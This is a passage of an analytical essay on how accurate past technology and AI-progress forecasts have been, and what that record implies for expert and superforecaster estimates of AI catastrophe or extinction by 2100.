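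Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the novelists' casual remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and weighed opposing arguments. He adds that even a hit rate like Asimov's would justify taking the AI forecasts seriously. But that depends on the missing benchmark. If half of the technologies that clever people seriously discuss arrive within 50 years, Asimov's record shows only that he discussed typical ones.

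### Vague wording and missing probabilities

Muehlhauser reviewed this literature to learn how far Open Philanthropy should rely on long-range forecasts, and concluded that he could learn very little from it. One reason is vague wording. The 1964 RAND report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew from thousands of users to billions, so the decade in which that prediction came true depends on how many users count as "wide access".

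Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Researchers can't measure calibration when forecasts don't include probabilities. Mullins's team treated "likely" and "probably" as predictions that an event would happen, and discarded forecasts that used "may" or "could". If a forecaster calls ten events likely, meaning 70%, and seven of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated, but the team would count three failures.

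The team also treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This led to some odd results, which are described in the notes to Open Philanthropy's post. In 1975 someone predicted which antennas three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The team marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the team counted the forecast as a failure because employment had reached 55% five years early. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing any major conclusion from it.

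Many of the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even for the most prominent exercises, Muehlhauser found no sign that the forecasters or their funders later checked how accurate the forecasts were. He also doubts that old forecasts resemble the ones his own organisation makes. Its staff know Tetlock's results and have practised calibration, which should help, but they often forecast unprecedented events with no obvious base rate.

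### Survivorship and hindsight

The forecasts that get scored are a biased sample of those that people made. Readers remember and reprint the striking successes and a few comic failures, and lose most of the rest. Muehlhauser complains that people on both sides argue from such anecdotes. Starting from a complete document, as Mullins did, reduces this bias, but many forecasts still drop out because nobody can verify them. Mullins's team considered 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but verified only 435, of which 152 were hits. The true hit rate would be 20% if all the unverified forecasts were misses and 63% if they were all hits.

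Hit rates also leave out events that nobody predicted, so a forecaster can score 100% by making one safe prediction and missing everything else that matters. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their own study, because an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as badly as one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives.

Hindsight affects the judges as well. When a judge knows which technologies exist, a vague description tends to look like one of them. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated predictions include "pervasive business use of computers", which sounds obvious now, but we can't easily tell how obvious it was in 1967. Hindsight can also make a sensible forecast look silly. The RAND report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light "rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins's team pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942, and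 suspected that they had misunderstood the prediction.

One remedy, suggested by Muehlhauser, would be to compare old forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a straight-line extrapolation of earlier data. Researchers have to run the poll before the outcome is known. They can do the extrapolation decades later, but only for subjects with good historical statistics.

### Subjects with long statistical records

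Population changes slowly. A US government report of 1980 predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high. About half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1975, which removed much of the uncertainty.

Only 17 of 40 forecasts from a 1969 UN report on urban and rural population count as hits in Mullins's study, but the 30% rule is a strange way to judge population forecasts because the percentage error it allows depends on the growth rate. For a forecast made 31 years ahead, the rule allows an error of about nine years. A city growing by 2% a year changes by about 20% in that time, so a forecast for 2000 can be wrong by nearly a fifth and still count as a hit. A country growing by 0.5% a year changes by less than 5%, so a forecast that is 6% too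 high counts as a miss. A better test of how well demographers forecast population would be to measure the percentage error and compare it with the error from extending the previous trend.

Researchers can generate many old forecasts of economic statistics by giving a statistical model only the data up to some past year. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) tested models this way at horizons of up to 50 years, using long-run annual data from many countries. Each model produced a range that should contain the later outcome 68% of the time. For growth in GDP per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, the ranges from several models did contain it about 68% of the time in the median country.

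This method avoids most of Muehlhauser's complaints, since the forecasts are precise, include probabilities and can be scored without a judge. The results don't contradict the much shorter limit that Breitung and Knüppel found for forecasts of GDP growth, because a range can be well calibrated simply by being wide.

The record contains less independent evidence than it seems to, though. A century of data contains only two 50-year periods that don't overlap, and wars and depressions affect many countries at once, so adding countries adds fewer independent tests than their number suggests. The researchers also chose their models after the events, using methods that nobody had in 1950.

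## Forecasts of AI progress scored so far

Many AI forecasts give probabilities and state exactly what would count as success, which avoids some of the problems with old technology forecasts. But few of the forecasts scored so far looked more than three years ahead, so we can't learn much from them about how accuracy declines over decades. They matter here because they were made by the same kinds of people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and in one case by the same people.

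### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks forecast near-term events as well as the chance of human extinction by 2100. They discussed their forecasts in teams from June to October, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive written arguments. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out, rewards for distant questions depended on how well participants predicted other people's answers.

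By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Three questions were about how well AI systems would score on benchmarks (standard tests), and a fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. "Domain experts" are people forecasting in their own field, here AI.

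| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both expected slower progress than occurred. But the same improvements in language models probably raised performance on all four outcomes, so the four questions may amount to little more than one test of how fast each group thought AI would improve. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the domain experts' about 1 in 500. If the outcomes always occurred together, the joint chances would be 2.3% and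 8.6%.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million.

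So the participants weren't too cautious about new technology in general. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, but the results would be the same if specialists were always optimistic about their own subject.

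Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The medians of everyone's forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

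The two rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" rule must have done very badly on the AI questions, where even people who expected improvement expected too little. So its good overall result came from other subjects, and it would be a mistake to rely on it for AI.

### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

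The organisers found no sign that the people who forecast near-term events best held distinctive views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test could easily have missed a weak relationship between skill and risk estimates, so the two may still be related. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to count as statistically significant. Luck also affects people's scores on 38 questions, which tends to make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. For example, if the true correlation is 0.3 but skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores, the expected observed correlation is 0.15, and the test would miss the relationship about half the time.

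The near-term questions also gave the two sides few chances to prove each other wrong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon show they were wrong. But people who agree about the next three years can also have good reasons to disagree about the next eighty.

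According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, only nine of the AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and only five gave the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median of those five was 9%, compared with 1% for superforecasters, so the groups' scores will differ somewhat when the question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Nobody has yet made this comparison for forecasts about AI.

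### Earlier forecasts of AI milestones

Forecasters had underestimated AI before the tournament. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran a forecasting contest between 2021 and 2023 that also included the MATH test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated the scores, which fell far into the upper tail of their predictions.

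An older set of forecasts shows no such tendency. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as transcribing speech as well as a human or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The median forecasts implied that about nine of the tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were.

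Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. To look for a shared bias, he recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task to take a longer or shorter time.

| Adjustment to the forecast waiting times | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

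Shifting all the forecasts by the same amount, in either direction, would have made them worse. The researchers expected too little progress in writing and coding and too much in games and robotics, but these errors roughly cancelled out.

Ten of the 32 tasks became feasible, so someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. However, Levermore rounded most of the researchers' forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which he estimates made their score 5–10% worse. Correcting for that would make their score roughly 10% better than that of the constant 31% forecast.

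For 28 of the 32 tasks, the researchers' median forecast gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2026. Scoring the forecasts again now would be a much better test, and it would include the years of fastest progress.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict the state of AI a year later. The 421 people who answered mostly came through its newsletter and social media. They expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to score their answers. The table covers five tests related to AI research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, and scores on the other four tests are percentages.

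| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual | Forecast error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 | −25.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | −20 | −47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 | −48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 | −38.7 |

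The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five tests, usually by a wide margin. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had thought that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they might draw scrutiny.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors nearly cancelled. The starting scores in the table also make a forecast of "no change" look less accurate than it would have been for someone who answered late. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had already reached 71.7%, so a late forecast of "no change"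 would have missed by only 9 points.

Many participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so most participants judged their own uncertainty reasonably well one year ahead. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

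The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the round that began on 20 April 2026, the institute asked about AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. At a success rate of 80%, the best AI then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

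On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. AI had achieved over 80% of the expected increase in less than three weeks. The record can only rise, so the median forecasts will be right only if progress nearly stops.

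In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in many forecasts from the previous 18 months. Todd, a writer on AI, had joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

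In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. His scoring is informal, and he chose the comparisons after seeing the results, but he includes his own failures. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

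The choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more than forecasting a few months further ahead. AI Digest's respondents expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel answered months later, about a date a year further on, and still expected less than 32%.

Many individuals have instead expected faster progress than occurred. One person in *2025 in AI predictions* expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Each year, the State of AI Report (2026) makes predictions for the following twelve months and later grades them itself. It counts 31 hits (53%), 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions it made from 2018 to 2024. Most were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so the hit rate may be better than it looks.

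### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. It tells a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026, and he meant it as his best guess at a plausible future. Three people have since graded it, two of whom had a stake in the result.

The most systematic attempt is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It splits the story into separate predictions and scores them, based on about an hour of mostly intuitive judgment.

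| Year described | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

This is a rare case in which one person forecast the same subject at several horizons on the same day, and the share of correct predictions falls with distance, as expected. But there are so few predictions that a gap this large in this direction would appear about one time in nine even if those for 2022 and 2024 were equally likely to be right. Each year of the story also builds on the one before, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

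Kokotajlo graded the essay himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). A year before ChatGPT, he predicted widely used chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, and a shift from larger models towards models that work for longer before answering. He also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split Americans into separate internets, but he now thinks he basically got that wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

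The third person to grade the essay was Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions, including US restrictions on chip exports, which Kokotajlo expected in 2024 but which came in 2022. All three graders knew the outcomes, and people are discussing this essay in 2026 largely because it did well. We don't know how many similar essays from 2021 failed.

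The later scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025 and describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded it by pace, where 50% means that events take twice as long as the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace for 2025 at about 65%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. So forecasters could still overestimate the speed of AI progress in 2025, when much of the later evidence that they underestimate it was already accumulating.

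By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's own contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

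### How far survey dates moved

For most of the past decade, people who wanted an expert view on when AI would match humans used AI Impacts' surveys. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds used nearly identical questions, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates by which respondents gave this a 50% chance are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how unstable such forecasts can be.

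| Round | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports three surveys that asked researchers when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. The date by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. We can't score these forecasts yet, but if machines ever reach this level, at least one of the last two dates will be off by six and a half years or more.

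Some of the instability comes from how researchers ask the question. In 2016, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 40 years. Those who were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Respondents also put the full automation of every occupation 122 years away, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The results also depend on the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2016 result is sometimes given as 2056, from the median answer of 40 years, and sometimes as 2061.

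One answer from a later survey already looks badly wrong. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had forecast a 7% chance of AI solving such a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027.

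People who frequently revise their forecasts have also made large changes, in both directions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts is for when an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, he moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, it was November 2027.

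### Random error and shared bias

Forecasts can be wrong because of unforeseeable events or because the forecasters share a mistaken view of the trend. Unforeseeable events push some outcomes above the forecast and others below it, so the errors tend to cancel out over many unrelated questions. A mistaken view of the trend pushes every forecast in the same direction, and asking more people who share that view won't correct the error.

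The two kinds of error also grow at different rates. Error from accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of the forecast's length, while error from a mistaken growth rate compounds. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. If four months is right, a forecast that still used 5.5 would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year, 3.1 after two and 5.5 after three.

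The table arranges the main forecasts of AI capabilities by their horizon.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April 2026, on task length | 8 months | Too slow |
| AI 2027, on 2025 | Up to 9 months | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, on 2025 | About 1 year | Mixed, with the largest miss too slow |
| Expert panel, August 2025, on FrontierMath | 16 months | Too slow |
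| 2022 tournament, on four AI outcomes | 2–3 years | Too slow |
| 2016 survey, on 32 tasks | 5.5 years | None overall |

Random error probably grows with the forecast horizon, as it does in other fields, but these results don't show it. Different people answered different questions in different years, and the longest forecasts show the least bias. Only Kokotajlo's essay allows a clean comparison across horizons, and its sample is too small to be conclusive. Measuring the growth in error would require matched questions at several horizons.

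There is better evidence that forecasters erred in the same direction. From 2021 to 2026, broad groups of experts and superforecasters repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The two exceptions were forecasts by people who already expected very fast progress.

Even so, these forecasters may not have a lasting bias. All their forecasts concern one technology in one short period. A single unexpectedly good method, such as training models to reason at length before answering, would have made everyone's forecasts too low on every mathematics and coding test, even if those forecasts were sensible when made. The 2016 survey suggests that AI researchers as a group had no overall bias before this period. A correction based on the past few years would therefore help only if AI progress keeps exceeding forecasts. It would have made the 2016 forecasts worse, and AI 2027's predictions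 for 2025 worse still.

### From test scores to effects on society

Most of these forecasts are about how well AI does on tests, and a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect on the world. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, which consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools.

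Forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in both directions. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

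Some predicted effects are hard to score even afterwards. Kokotajlo says he can't tell whether AI propaganda is negligible or as widespread as he predicted, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

In the AI Digest survey, the scored questions closest to forecasting danger were about OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to measure skill. A rating also reflects what OpenAI thinks a model could help someone do, so it can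 rise without anyone causing harm.

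## What the evidence implies for estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100

Nobody can yet score an estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100. The implications of scored forecasts for such an estimate depend on the exact question its forecasters answered, and the best-known estimates are answers to several different questions.

### The main estimates

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They also estimated the chance of what the organisers called a catastrophe, in which AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

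In May and June 2026, the organisers asked their expert panel about catastrophe again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives two sets of answers, one for slow and one for rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

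| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

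These are all medians, and the 2022 figures come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, according to Hadshar. Individuals disagreed much more than the medians show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

The 2026 experts' overall estimate of catastrophe by 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. That is below the 12% from 2022, although AI had since improved faster than most forecasters expected. But different people answered each time, and the 2022 figure comes from only 30 people, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried.

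One question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which reached far more people, asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. The question had no deadline, and it counted futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control. The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

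Definitions matter even more for smaller disasters. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by that date. *New paper*, a summary of a study of 272 AI experts, reports much higher estimates. Its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But "catastrophic" in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, and people can interpret the last very broadly.

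### The argument from horizon

Someone who rejects the estimates for 2100 because the date is too far away might reason as follows:

1. Forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens.
2. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting an event like an AI catastrophe decades ahead.
3. An estimate for 2100 is a forecast of that kind.
4. Governments should ignore a probability if the people who gave it have shown no skill at that kind of forecast.

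In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

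Distance in time plays only a small part in their argument. They accept that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid, even though the next large impact may be extremely far off, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The main obstacle with AI, then, is that nothing comparable has happened before, and this applies equally to a forecast for next year.

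Researchers might be able to avoid the long wait for results by using methods such as reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used to reward people for predicting each other's answers to distant questions. In theory, the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to think carefully about the truth. The participants who did best at this were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%.

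This is weak evidence for the lower figures. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who enters a similar tournament now can start from the published medians.

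### Does skill run out?

The scored forecasts generally support the first premise. But skill does not always disappear within a few decades, as many people assume it does. In Tetlock's 25-year study, both the nuclear specialists and the border forecasters still beat the base rate at the end.

However, those forecasters were predicting familiar kinds of events. Countries had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, and borders had often changed. Nobody knows how much of the specialists' skill would carry over to an event that has never happened, so Narayanan and Kapoor are correct in their narrower premise that nobody has shown skill at forecasting AI catastrophe.

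It also applies to every group of forecasters, including the one they trust more. They write that if we trust any of the tournament's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because past research found that domain experts are less accurate. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI.

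### "By 2100" includes next year

The third premise is misleading because a catastrophe by 2100 could happen in any year until then. An estimate of the risk by 2100 covers all 74 years, only the last few of which are more than 70 years away.

Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% from 2027 to 2040, while people are still learning to control advanced AI, and 0.05% from 2041 onwards. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then 9.5%, of which 6.8 percentage points come from the years before 2041. These figures are invented to show how much an error about one period matters.

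| Yearly hazard, 2027–2040 | Yearly hazard, 2041–2100 | Chance by the end of 2040 | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.005% | 6.8% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 51% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Suppose a forecaster expects a 6.8% chance of catastrophe by 2040 but has no idea whether the annual risk after that is 0.005% or 0.5%. She can still put the total risk by 2100 between 7% and 31%. Her uncertainty about the later years makes this range wide, but the total can't fall below 6.8% unless she lowers her estimate for the next 14 years.

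The objection that forecasts become less accurate with distance is therefore stronger against people who expect most of the danger to come late in the century. We can roughly identify them by dividing each group's estimate for 2050 by its estimate for 2100.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Share of the risk by 2100 that falls by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 37% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 8% |
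| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 42% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 34% |
| Experts, 2026, slow or rapid progress | Catastrophe | 50% |

These shares are approximate, because the medians for different dates may come from different people, but the two groups differ greatly on extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly hazard of about 0.0015% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.007% after that, nearly five times as high. The AI experts' medians imply a yearly hazard that falls slightly, from about 0.05% to 0.04%. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which sceptics about AI risk tend to find more believable than the experts' estimate.

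### What to believe when foresight runs out

A forecaster who can't tell whether the world is heading for an AI catastrophe in the 2080s should fall back on a prior, which is the probability she would give before looking at any evidence specific to the case. A weather forecaster does the same when she gives the average rainfall for a day next spring. Answering 0% would be a mistake, because that requires confidence that the catastrophe won't happen.

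If she has some foresight left, she can mix the two:

estimate = prior + w × (result of her own analysis − prior)

Here w is the weight her analysis deserves, from 0 to 1. It has the same role as the fraction r^h in the persistence model and shrinks as the horizon lengthens. If her analysis gives 10%, her final estimate depends on her prior as follows.

| Weight on her analysis | Prior of 0.02% | Prior of 2% | Prior of 20% |
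|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| 0 | 0.02% | 2% | 20% |

If a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% concludes that she can't predict as far ahead as 2100, her estimate should move toward her prior, which may be lower or higher than 10%. For the same reason, a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% might have to raise it.

People can defend very different priors. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and a rate of one extinction per 300,000 years implies a risk of about 0.02% over 74 years. But none of those years included advanced AI. Someone who starts instead from the extinction of other human species after ours spread might choose a prior of 20% or higher, although AI systems are not another human species. If a forecaster gives her own analysis almost no weight, her estimate depends almost entirely on which prior she chooses.

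### How starting points affect the published estimates

Something like this seems to have happened in the surveys. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on how to ask the public about extinction. When people gave a percentage, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

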